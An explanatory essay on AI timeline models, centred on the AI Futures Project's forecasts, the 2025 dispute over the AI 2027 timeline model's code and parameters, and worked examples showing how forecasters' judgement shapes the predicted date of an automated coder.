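# Fitting AI timeline models to prior intuitions, and how to tell honest calibration from motivated parameter choice

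## What is an AI timeline model, and where does judgement enter it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. People have made these forecasts for decades, often from intuition alone. A timeline model makes the forecast more explicit by using equations and numerical inputs to produce a probability distribution over the date. The inputs, called parameters, are numbers that somebody has measured, estimated from data or set by judgement.

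The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027* and the dispute over its timeline model, maintains one of the most detailed AI timeline models. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the current version, includes a short history of the approach. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil reasoned from the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train something like a human brain and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson then added a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and got 2040 with the settings he chose. With newer figures for computing power and algorithms, Davidson's equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s.

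Data can update some parameters in that way, but many others have no data to settle them, so authors set them by judgement. Critics say that authors adjust such models until the output matches the date they already believed. Defenders reply that putting an intuition into a model makes it explicit, tests it and sometimes changes it.

A prior intuition is what the forecaster believes about the date, or about a parameter, before running the model. Fitting to an intuition means choosing parameters or equations so that the output agrees with that belief. Honest calibration means setting parameters for reasons the forecaster would have accepted whatever date resulted. Motivated parameter choice means setting them, knowingly or not, because of the date they produce. Because forecasters can do this unknowingly, it is hard to distinguish from honest calibration. Two forecasters can publish identical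 numbers, one through honest calibration and the other through motivated choice, and both can sincerely report that they calibrated honestly.

### What comes out of the model

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's probability distribution for that date, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, meaning he thought the milestone was as likely to come before that month as after it. A median doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, but he put a 10% chance on arrival before June 2027 and another 10% on arrival after October 2070.

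Distributions like these come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster gives each parameter a range of values, some likelier than others, instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from every range, runs the equations, records the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by 2030 is the model's probability that it will arrive by then. The drawing is mechanical, but the forecaster chooses the ranges and decides which parameters should tend to be high together. The AI Futures Project, for example, built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste, the skill of picking good experiments. The results therefore reflect only the uncertainty that the forecaster put in.

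The model output is the distribution that the equations return. The forecaster may not believe it, and corrects it for whatever the model leaves out to reach an all-things-considered forecast. The two can differ widely. In December 2025, the model returned a median of late 2030 with Lifland's parameters, while his all-things-considered forecast was mid-2032.

### Equations, values, corrections

Judgement enters before anyone picks a number, because someone has to choose the equations. The December 2025 model extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, had assumed exponential growth, in which the horizon doubles at steady intervals. Kokotajlo preferred superexponential growth, in which each doubling comes sooner, or needs less input,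 than the one before. His reason was theoretical. He expected some future AI to outperform humans on tasks of every length, and no finite horizon describes such a system, so the curve should at some point shoot upwards.

When Kokotajlo swapped in a plain exponential and left the other parameters alone, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. But he wasn't sure he should leave them alone, because a different curve changes what a given horizon means, and so changes the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The right parameter values therefore depend partly on the equation, and a critic who changes only one or the other may be testing a model that nobody would defend.

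Authors can also make a choice of this kind without noticing. The group's earlier model assumed that improvements in software efficiency never get harder to find, and the group writes that it had not realised it was assuming this. By contrast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes its choice openly. It simplifies the AI Futures Project's equations, adopts "deliberately conservative assumptions" and gets a median of late 2032 for more than 99% automation of AI research and development. That is a different milestone from the Automated Coder, so the dates are not directly comparable. Authors who pick cautious assumptions let the likely result influence the choice, but calling the assumptions "conservative" tells the reader which way they lean.

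Judgement also enters through the parameter values. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values are grounded in empirical data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Readers who disagree with them can change them on the group's website and see how the forecast date changes.

Judgement enters last when forecasters correct the model's output. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and because it leaves out possible shortages of training data. He had some reason to trust this instinct. When the group's previous model gave December 2028 for a similar, slightly stronger milestone, he forecast 2030, which by late 2025 he thought looked closer to right. A correction can also leave the median largely unchanged. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead's run gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January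 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

A forecaster who dislikes a model's output can adjust the forecast in two ways. They can change a parameter, which leaves no trace unless the old version survives somewhere. Or they can publish the original output alongside a corrected number, so anyone can see the gap and ask about it.

### A small model, worked through

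The August 2026 post contains a timeline model small enough to check by hand, which most are not. Lifland and colleagues had become dissatisfied with time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and because people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. They prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

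An uplift of 1x means no speedup at all. The model therefore tracks the excess, uplift minus one, and assumes that it doubles at a constant interval. The wait until the Automated Coder is then:

wait = doubling time × log₂ [ (uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1) ]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1x, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from mid-August 2026. Engineers' uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November, 17x in April 2028 and 20x about five weeks later, in May 2028.

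Assuming a constant doubling time is a judgement. Lifland and colleagues call exponential growth a reasonable default that roughly matches their past estimates. But they expect growth to become superexponential close to the milestone, which their full model includes and the simple formula leaves out. This is one reason not to expect the formula to match Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median, which was half a year earlier.

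May 2028 is not the group's current view either. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The largest single reason for the forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The August model is still better for studying judgement, because it was published with a reason for each of Kokotajlo's three numbers.

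No measurement gives the 2x figure for current uplift. Kokotajlo arrived at it by weighing several that disagree. The low estimates come from an experiment by METR (2026), which randomly allowed or barred AI on each task that 57 open-source developers submitted. Developers who had taken part in an earlier study finished 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster (speedups of roughly 1.2x and 1.04x). Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks the estimates are too low, since some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment also did not measure engineers at an AI company.

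At the high end, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about its model Claude Mythos Preview and reported in April 2026 a geometric mean "on the order of 4×", with a wide spread. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research doubted this figure. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed about 1.75x for research engineering and complained that the survey's question was not public. How the staff understood the question matters, because people who use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped can give a much higher answer to "How much slower would this week's tasks have gone without AI?" than to "How much faster would everyone have to work, with no AI, to be equally useful?" Greenblatt had also privately given Kokotajlo an estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour in general, from which Kokotajlo inferred that the figure for coding alone must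 be higher.

Better data would help less than one might hope, because converting even a simple count into an uplift requires an equation. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers split their time between coding and other work in fixed proportions, the speedup per hour of coding is also 8x. If coding substitutes easily for other work, researchers will have spent more of their hours on it, and a 4.2x speedup would explain the increase. If it substitutes poorly, they will have spent fewer hours on it, and the speedup must be about 23x. All three estimates would be lower if the code had also become wordier. The evidence therefore makes some speedup likely, but Kokotajlo's choice of 2x rather than 1.5x or 4x is a judgement.

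Lifland and colleagues use a doubling time of 5 months, which is longer than the one they calculated. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25x for one model in September 2025 and 4x for another seven months later. The excess over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The later model was unusually capable for its date, so they recalculated as though it had arrived when the long-term trend would have produced it, and got 3.5 months.

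The authors suspect that employees exaggerate, but argue that this barely distorts a growth rate unless the exaggeration has also been growing. However, one survey's 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the other's 4x is a geometric mean over technical staff, so part of the apparent growth may come from the change of group and of statistic. Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time from 3.5 months to 5, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose "subjective sense" was that doubling takes longer. That change may well be right, but it adds more than six months to the wait on the basis of two colleagues' impressions.

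The post sets uplift at the Automated Coder milestone to 20x, a value nobody can have measured because no company has reached the milestone. The full AI Futures Model implies 32x in its median case, and the post lowers this because the model ignores the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than humans. The 20x figure therefore depends on judgement both in the full model's parameters and in the discount. A reader commenting on the post questioned whether uplift is the right kind of test at all, since a speedup multiplies the work of human engineers, and no speedup would produce anything with zero engineers. On that view, the evidence to look for is AI working without any human coders. The post's case for uplift is that the value corresponding to an Automated Coder is much less uncertain for uplift than for time horizons.

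Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as "something like a lower bound" on present uplift. If we use it in place of 2x and keep the other two numbers the same, the excess starts at 0.04 and still has to reach 19. That takes log₂(19/0.04) = 8.9 doublings, so the wait grows from 21 months to about 44, and the Automated Coder moves from May 2028 to the spring of 2030. In May 2028, when the original run reaches 20x, this run has reached only 1.76x.

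The formula depends on how far each speedup exceeds 1x. That excess is 25 times smaller for 1.04x than for 2x, so starting from 1.04x adds 4.6 doublings to the forecast. Kokotajlo has good reason not to believe the later date, because the 1.04x comes from a study with a known downward bias, published half a year before his forecast and carried out on people outside the AI companies. Still, it is the only one of the three figures backed by a randomised experiment, and replacing it with a considered guess brings the forecast forward by almost two years.

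Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing parameters, and say they did their best not to look at the results while doing so. They were attempting blind estimation, which means setting a parameter without knowing how it affects the result. Lifland, however, had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift parameters. Staying blind is hard with a formula this short, because anyone who has run it once knows that a lower starting uplift gives a later date. If an author already knew that a starting uplift of 2x gives May 2028 and 1.04x gives spring 2030 before choosing between them, the reader may learn little from the date beyond what the author already believed.

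## What was the dispute over the AI 2027 timeline model?

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal compared the code of the AI Futures Project's earlier timeline model with what the group had written about it. The argument that followed ran until December and included a very blunt accusation that forecasters tune their models, and an unusually frank answer from one of the forecasters.

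The model was one of several research supplements to *AI 2027*, the month-by-month story that the group had published that April. In the story, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligent by the end of the year. A superhuman coder can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The timeline model was the supplement meant to explain why 2027 was a plausible year.

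### The April 2025 model

One of the forecasters' two methods, the time-horizon method, started from METR's measurements. In early 2025 the best AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that took a human about 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Each then judged how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

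If a working year has 2,000 hours, Lifland's threshold was about 16 doublings away. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, reaching it would take six years. Under the model's version of superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so it would take about three. The model then shortened this time further, on the grounds that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

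Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower than exponential. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he told Filan (2026) that he had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but gave exponential growth similar weight because he didn't know of much empirical support for his view and many people disagreed with him.

The authors preferred a more elaborate method called benchmarks and gaps. It started from the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. It then extended time horizons up to a lower threshold and added a series of gaps between an AI that does well on tidy benchmark tasks and one that can do an engineer's whole job. The forecasters estimated the length of each gap directly. By titotal's count, their central estimates for the gaps totaled 24.5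 months, compared with about 18 for the time-horizon stage.

With Lifland's parameters, the time-horizon method gave a median of August 2027, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method gave December 2028. The group also showed results from forecasters at the company FutureSearch, whose median was 2032.

### What titotal found in the code

The RE-Bench step looked like one of the more empirical parts of the forecast. The write-up showed AI scores over time with a fitted logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. The curve reached the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027, with 80% confidence. titotal found that the code did not contain this calculation and instead used a range of dates supplied by each forecaster. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

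Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" these ranges. The group later added in a reply that the write-up had listed different dates for different forecasters, which could not all have come from one curve. The write-up had also justified departing from the curve on the grounds that it probably rose slightly too fast, since the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record score. That would explain why Lifland's median was later than the curve's, but not why Jurkovic's range was earlier. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a point-by-point assessment of the dispute, the blogger Zvi defended using a fitted curve as a starting point for judgement but thought Jurkovic's dates unreasonably early.

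titotal had overreached here too. The critique originally said that the write-up left the parameter out altogether, and called this a falsehood. In fact the parameter was in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal apologised and withdrew the word, but still held that the write-up implied that the curve's output went into the model. The group accepted that the text had been unclear and added a sentence saying that the dates were not derived from the curve alone.

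A related objection was weaker. The forecasters had assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0, a third above the best human score of 1.5. titotal refitted the curve without that assumption and found that AI had nearly reached its ceiling already, in which case it would never match the best human. Lifland replied that this fit levelled off at about 0.5, when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. As titotal also pointed out, it is very hard to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling until the data start to flatten. The forecasters therefore had to assume one, and 0.5 would be a bad assumption because existing solutions already exceed it.

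The second discrepancy concerned a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed past time horizons with a curve running through them and up to a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The graph also left out the two oldest AI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the curve looked worse with them included. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the timeline model and was meant only to give a rough sense of it. By then Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the story's prose, had both posted versions of the graph with newer AI systems added. Alexander wrote that these systems "land on the faster curve we predicted".

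One commenter called the graph deceptive. Lifland answered that he had meant to plot a real run of the model but ran out of time, and that he should have given it higher priority. He also said he had set the 15% "to roughly get SC at the right time", where SC is the superhuman coder. So by his own account, he chose the parameter for the date it produced. This had no effect on the forecast, because the curve only illustrated a date that the group had already picked for its story. But readers could not tell this from the graph, and a curve that passes through the data and reaches SC in 2027 looks like evidence for that date.

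Lifland then compared the curve with the simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The curve lay at the edge of those runs and was too high during 2025. The group found this somewhat reassuring, because new AI systems that fell on the published curve would have been above a typical run of the real model, so the graph had understated how fast progress was going. They were right about the direction, but a close match still looks like a success for the model's equations, even though the curve was not generated from them.

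titotal's most technical charge concerned the speedup that AI gives to AI research. The model needed a value for this speedup at every date, so it took an estimate for the present, about 1.1x, and another for the arrival of the superhuman coder, and filled in the values between them with an exponential curve. The same curve also gives values for the past, and titotal worked them out. It implied that AI research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same write-up, was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Further back, the speedup fell well below 1x, as if researchers without AI tools had been slower than researchers without AI tools.

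titotal concluded that the equation was simply wrong. To have a speedup of 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025, it would have needed a final speedup of only 1.17x, and then AI would hardly accelerate anything. Zvi thought the criticism technically correct but was less sure how much it mattered, because AI might help very little until it crossed some threshold of usefulness and then help a great deal. In June Lifland and Kokotajlo said that they had not had the chance to look into it deeply.

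They did immediately concede one of their arguments for superexponential growth. AI companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished system. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 after one. They had counted this shrinking delay as a reason to expect the trend to steepen. titotal showed that it supports the opposite conclusion, because if older systems sat unreleased for longer, progress measured by release dates looks faster than it really was. The group removed the argument, which was only a footnote. The mistake is consistent with collecting reasons for a curve they already favoured, but also with haste, since they were working right up to their deadline.

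### Tuned to a belief, or checking one?

titotal raised the possibility of tuning mostly in passing, with a warning that an over-complicated model risks "smuggling in the answer you want". A commenter named Thane made the accusation directly. After reading the authors' first reply, Thane wrote that the technical details seemed to be "free parameters fine-tuned to support the authors' intuitions", where the authors had not ignored them outright. Thane admitted that this was not a charitable way to put it. The reasoning was that if forecasters choose the type of curve, and the curve is very sensitive to its parameters, and they choose the parameters that feel right, they "might as well draw the graph by hand".

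Thane didn't think this made the forecast worthless. The authors had a good record on AI, so their intuitions deserved some weight, and playing with models had probably shaped those intuitions. But Thane had taken the forecast's marketing to suggest that it rested on a simple trend, which the authors had not adjusted and expected to continue. Thane considered that a different kind of evidence from competent people feeling that 2027 is about right and finding functions that agree.

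Lifland, replying only for himself, wrote that he had tried not to fine-tune the parameters to his existing beliefs, "though I of course probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that so many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast, and mostly agreed with Thane about the kind of evidence it was. He rejected the suggestion that an honest forecaster would use only unadjusted trends, because he didn't think anyone could forecast AI of this kind by straightforward extrapolation alone. He said the forecast did have some empirical support in METR's time horizons and RE-Bench. He also noted that the group had put three sets of results side by side at the top of the write-up, which should have suggested to readers that different parameters give very different dates.

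His admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because he could not have observed himself tuning the parameters implicitly, and any careful person would have conceded the same. The forecast dates are more informative. Lifland's own forecast was 2030, later than either method gave with his parameters. If he had been tuning the model to his own belief, the dates should have been closer. But free parameters can be tuned just as easily to a colleague's or a project's date, and the charge fits the story's date better. The time-horizon method gave a date five months after the story's March 2027, and the authors needed a model that made 2027 look plausible.

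Another commenter, habryka, thought that both critics and fans had misunderstood the model's purpose, which was to be a "sanity-check on whether the basic premise of the scenario checks out", like a rough calculation a blogger does halfway through a post to make sure an idea isn't crazy. In habryka's view, people who forecast something this complicated have a mental picture that must agree with far more facts than any small set of equations could include. The equations did not produce their beliefs, and nobody should judge the beliefs by the equations. Although habryka was not speaking for the authors, the comment added that any of them who disagreed were probably confused about where their own views came from.

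Anyone making this defence accepts Thane's claim that the belief came first, and disputes only whether people should have expected otherwise. Some people clearly did expect otherwise, since one participant in the discussion reported that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the supplements had not generated the story.

Kokotajlo replied that this went too far, and gave the history as he and Lifland remembered it. They chose 2027 because it was his median when they began writing in 2024. That median was based partly on arguments about how much AI would gain from more training on long tasks, and partly on a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps method. They then worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but changing the story to match would have taken a lot of work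 and changed none of its lessons, so they left it and said so in a footnote. He wrote that they would have rewritten the story if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible. He called habryka's description "somewhat accurate", though he thought it gave the modelling too little credit.

Lifland gave Filan much the same account a year later. He said the group had put its forecasts of computing power straight into the story, but that the forecasts of timelines and takeoff (the period from automated coding to superintelligence) came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of the story's milestones.

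If the model was a sanity check, it matters whether it could have failed. One commenter, Thane, doubted that it could, because forecasters who choose the function and set the parameters by hand can easily produce a trend that agrees with what they already think. Thane saw METR's plain doubling trend as better evidence because METR had obtained it independently of anyone's intuitions about 2027. Another commenter replied that METR's trend isn't enough for a forecast by itself either. METR's tasks are well specified, often with tests already written, and a trend in writing or graphic design would give a completely different horizon. Using METR's trend to forecast the automation of AI research takes many further assumptions, which also come from judgement.

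People also argued about who should have caught the errors. The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Zvi answered, "This is the peer! This is the review!" He thought a public post followed by a detailed rebuttal and a corrected model showed the system working. A reader objected that review normally comes before publication for good reason, since most of a work's readers read its first version. The timeline model had received little review of either kind. A team member estimated that the model took about 5% as much effort as the story. The group had sent it to everyone who received the later drafts, but almost none of them seem to have looked at it, and nobody had raised titotal's points.

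### The December corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that they thought the critique would not significantly change their overall median. They later crossed that out and wrote that it plausibly would. The group published its full reply in December 2025, shortly before it released the replacement model.

The largest single correction was to the speedup curve, where titotal had found a bug. Lifland had meant the model to track the excess over 1x, as the small formula of August 2026 does, but the code tracked the whole multiplier. Suppose the speedup starts at 1.1x and ends at 8.5x. Halfway along an exponential curve, the whole multiplier is the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06x. The excess goes from 0.1 to 7.5, so its halfway value is the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, which makes the speedup 1.87x. With the bug, the model therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would help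 researchers in the middle years. Extended backwards in time, the intended curve approaches 1x and never drops below it.

Some evidence supports Lifland's account that he had meant something else all along, although that is a convenient explanation to give after a critic has found a contradiction. The original code stored each speedup as the multiplier minus one, which would be an odd choice for someone who intended to use the whole multiplier. A reader had also suggested an equivalent fix in June, which was to treat human-driven progress as constant and let only the AI-driven part grow exponentially.

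Fixing this bug alone moved the time-horizon method's median date later by nine months and removed the contradiction titotal had found. Before looking at the corrected backcast, the group collected estimates of past speedups from six people, and the corrected curve came reasonably close to them. This is a fairly weak test, because all six had some connection with the project and nobody has measured the true values. The corrected superexponential curve also fitted METR's past time horizons much better than before, while the exponential one fitted worse. The group attributed the better fit largely to luck, since they had never run the backcast before publishing. They wrote that they would have found the bug if they had.

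The group then corrected the errors and made the improvements that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, and added a few small changes of its own. With Lifland's parameters, these changes together moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland told Filan that Johnson had led him to notice problems with the model before titotal did, but had never written a long post about them.

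The authors called corrections of this size normal in a young field and stressed that 30% is still a serious possibility. Zvi had already judged in June that the criticisms affected only the dates, not the basic argument. Both points are fair if the claim was that 2027 could not be ruled out. But a timeline model is meant to estimate dates, and this one had moved 2027 from more likely than not to less likely than not without any new evidence about AI. The corrected median was also close to 2030, the date Lifland had believed in all along, so his intuition had been a better guide than his code. This suggests that he had not adjusted the model to fit his belief, but also that the model had not been much of a check on it.

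The group also conceded several smaller points. It agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon data, and it dropped the step from the new model. It accepted that it had handled one parameter badly, because the benchmarks-and-gaps method assumed that time horizons would be doubling about every three months by the time AI matched the best humans on RE-Bench, even in runs with exponential growth, where the doubling time should have stayed at 4.5 months. It conceded that one of the gap estimates might be inconsistent with superexponential growth. It also found a second bug, in the code that drew the website's graph. The intended curve would have been fairly typical of the model's runs.

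The group rejected titotal's claim that the write-up had "straight up" misrepresented the code. It thought its explanations had been poor, and that it had corrected them where titotal showed they could mislead. That seems about right, given the RE-Bench table, which titotal had missed. The graph is harder to excuse as a poor explanation, although the group was correct that it never claimed in the caption that the model had produced the graph.

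The two sides ended further apart on superexponential growth than they began. The group admitted that its thinking in April had been underdeveloped, and then said that the 45% should have been higher. By 2026 Lifland put it at about 90%. He relied on the argument that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, and now also on an argument about skills. He argued that an AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge to go from one-minute to two-minute tasks, but that to go from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks it mostly needs to get a little better at planning and at noticing its mistakes. Those abilities carry over from one task to another, so the later doublings should be easier.

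titotal had questioned this in June. With the model's central parameters, AI would go from thousand-year tasks to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks. A human who takes on an enormous project learns new subjects along the way, and the equivalent for an AI might be new data and retraining, which take longer than five weeks. METR's data could not settle the matter, as the authors acknowledged. They said that the recent speedup in time horizons was not strong evidence for their curve, and that they relied more on the conceptual arguments.

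The remaining disagreements were about method. titotal thought that a model with so little data behind it should be simple. METR's graph had 11 data points, while the time-horizon method had about nine parameters and the benchmarks-and-gaps method added roughly five more. Normally the concern would be overfitting, where a model has so many adjustable numbers that it fits the noise in its data. Zvi replied that many of these numbers were far from free, and that the authors had not chosen them to fit the past data. That answers the worry about overfitting, but if the data did not set the numbers, judgement did, which makes the worry about tuning worse. The authors gave a better answer. They had to account for AI-assisted research and other factors somehow, and if they left these out of the equations, they would adjust the final date by feel, and nobody could inspect the adjustment.

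titotal's deepest objection was to people making life decisions on the strength of what the critique called "shoddy toy models". A physicist expects a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good match with data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. The group replied that people choosing a career or a course of study already rely on some guess about AI, whether or not they state it, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland had also defended the model as the least bad one available. Thane found that unsatisfying, since a model can be the best of its kind and still not be good enough to use, and Zvi agreed with the principle but thought this model passed. Lifland has not moved on this. When Filan asked him about the critique in 2026, he said that he accepted some of its specific criticisms of the forecast and rejected basically all of its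 arguments about the value of the exercise.

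## What does a forecaster gain by fitting a model to an intuition?

The AI Futures Project replied to titotal that modelling plus judgement beats judgement alone. If so, the modelling must add something. A forecaster might fit a model to an intuition to state the intuition precisely, to test whether it agrees with their other beliefs, or to persuade other people. The case for fitting is strongest for testing and weakest for persuasion, where readers can easily mistake a restated belief for a finding.

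### Turning a feeling into numbers

Someone who says "around the end of 2027" gives a listener very little to argue with. Kokotajlo's three numbers (an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x at the Automated Coder) are much easier to dispute. A colleague can accept two and reject the third, and then they both know what they disagree about.

Statisticians use a formal version of this, called prior elicitation. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, define it as drawing out an expert's subjective knowledge in a structured way and expressing it as probability distributions. Often an analyst questions the expert, so the expert doesn't need to know the statistics. The AI Futures Project's forecasters mostly have to act as both analyst and expert.

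An astronomer can have a direct opinion about a star's weight because the weight means something even without a statistical model of the star. Mikkola and colleagues point out that in less precise fields, many parameters mean something only inside their own model. This is especially awkward for timeline models. For example, the AI Futures Model represents superexponential growth with a multiplier that sets how much less progress in computing power and efficiency each doubling of the time horizon takes than the one before. Hardly anyone has a gut feeling about whether this multiplier should be 0.9 or 0.97.

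Lifland found it easier to judge how hard it is to get from one task length to another than to choose the parameter directly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he explained that he first wrote down these judgments, for example comparing the step from one-minute to five-minute tasks with the step from 100-year to 500-year tasks. He did this without seeing what his answers implied for the parameter, then picked the value that came closest to them.

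Both jumps in that example are fivefold, so each takes 2.3 doublings. With working years of 2,000 hours, about 23.5 doublings separate one minute from 100 years. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as much progress as the last, the later jump takes 0.9^23.5 = 0.084 times as much as the earlier one, or about a twelfth. With 0.97 it takes about half as much, and with 0.99 about four-fifths. So a forecaster who chooses 0.9 should be prepared to say that the later jump is twelve times easier, which is a claim people can have an opinion about, even if a shaky one.

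A fitted model does not capture all of the intuition. Lifland told AXRP that the function did not exactly fit his beliefs. He also gave some weight to matching past data, but felt conflicted about this because his reasons for expecting superexponential growth hardly depended on that data.

No one has shown that elicitation makes forecasts much better, either. Mikkola and colleagues write that practitioners mostly set their priors ad hoc, and that the field lacks convincing success stories. Testing a method properly would require recruiting experts to build complicated models over weeks or months. For now, the main argument for stating an intuition this way is that other people can see and dispute it.

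### Running the calculation backwards

The three-parameter uplift model from August 2026 is simple enough to solve for a belief instead of a date:

doubling time = wait ÷ log₂ [ (uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1) ]

To go from Kokotajlo's 2x to his 20x, the excess over 1x has to double 4.25 times. A forecaster who expects the Automated Coder by the end of 2027, 16.5 months after mid-August 2026, therefore needs a doubling time of about 3.9 months. One who expects it by the end of 2030 has 52.5 months and needs a doubling time of about 12.4 months. The forecaster then has to judge whether the required doubling time is believable.

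A doubling time of 3.9 months is plausible. It is slightly longer than the 3.5 months that Lifland and colleagues calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, so someone who expects 2027 only has to trust those surveys a bit more than Kokotajlo did. Someone who expects 2030 needs a doubling time of 12.4 months, more than three times as long as the surveys imply. That could be right, since the surveys asked different groups of people and the trend might be about to slow. Fitting the model turns "2030 feels right" into a claim about software engineers that somebody could check fairly soon. By August 2027, the uplift would be about 3x with a doubling time of 12.4 months, compared with about 9.5x with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

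The answer also depends on the starting uplift, which nobody knows. This table keeps 20x for the Automated Coder and shows the doubling time each belief would require.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder by end of 2027 | Automated Coder by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 1.9 months | 5.9 months |
| 1.2x | 2.5 months | 8.0 months |
| 2x | 3.9 months | 12.4 months |
| 4x | 6.2 months | 19.7 months |

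A forecaster who starts from 1.04x, the lowest figure in METR's experiment, can expect the milestone at the end of 2030 and still think that uplift is growing quickly. If they instead accept Anthropic's 4x, the excess would have to take nearly 20 months to double, though the same company's surveys show it growing twelvefold in seven months. The calculation shows which beliefs are hard to combine with a 2030 forecast, but it doesn't refute that forecast.

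Kokotajlo's own numbers can be put through the same test. Anthropic's heavy users reported 1.25x in September 2025. If that was accurate and uplift was 2x by mid-August 2026, the excess over 1x quadrupled in under eleven months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, close to his 5. But he got 2x partly by discounting Anthropic's later figure of 4x, and if staff were exaggerating in the later survey, they were probably exaggerating in the earlier one too. Cutting the excess to a third in both surveys, which takes 4x to 2x, puts September 2025 at 1.08x and the doubling time at about 3 months. He can hold both 2x and 5 months only if he thinks the later survey was more inflated than the earlier one, or that the trend is slowing. Either is plausible, but the reason Lifland and colleagues gave for his choice of 5 months was deference to colleagues.

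A forecaster who finds a clash like this can change a parameter, the equation or the date. This is a search for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for the state people reach by going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure, until the two agree. Here the two sides are the forecaster's beliefs about parameters and their belief about the date. The procedure tests the date only if the forecaster is willing to revise it. A forecaster who revises only the parameters will always reach agreement, but will learn only which parameter values their original date requires.

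Forecasters sometimes trust the model over their intuitive dates. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noticed "a clash between what the model says and my more intuitive sense". His intuition was that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and that events would follow the *AI 2027* story with a delay of a year or two. He wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that his intuitions were probably wrong and that he was mostly going with the model, but he still gave them some weight because they had served him well before. He kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides.

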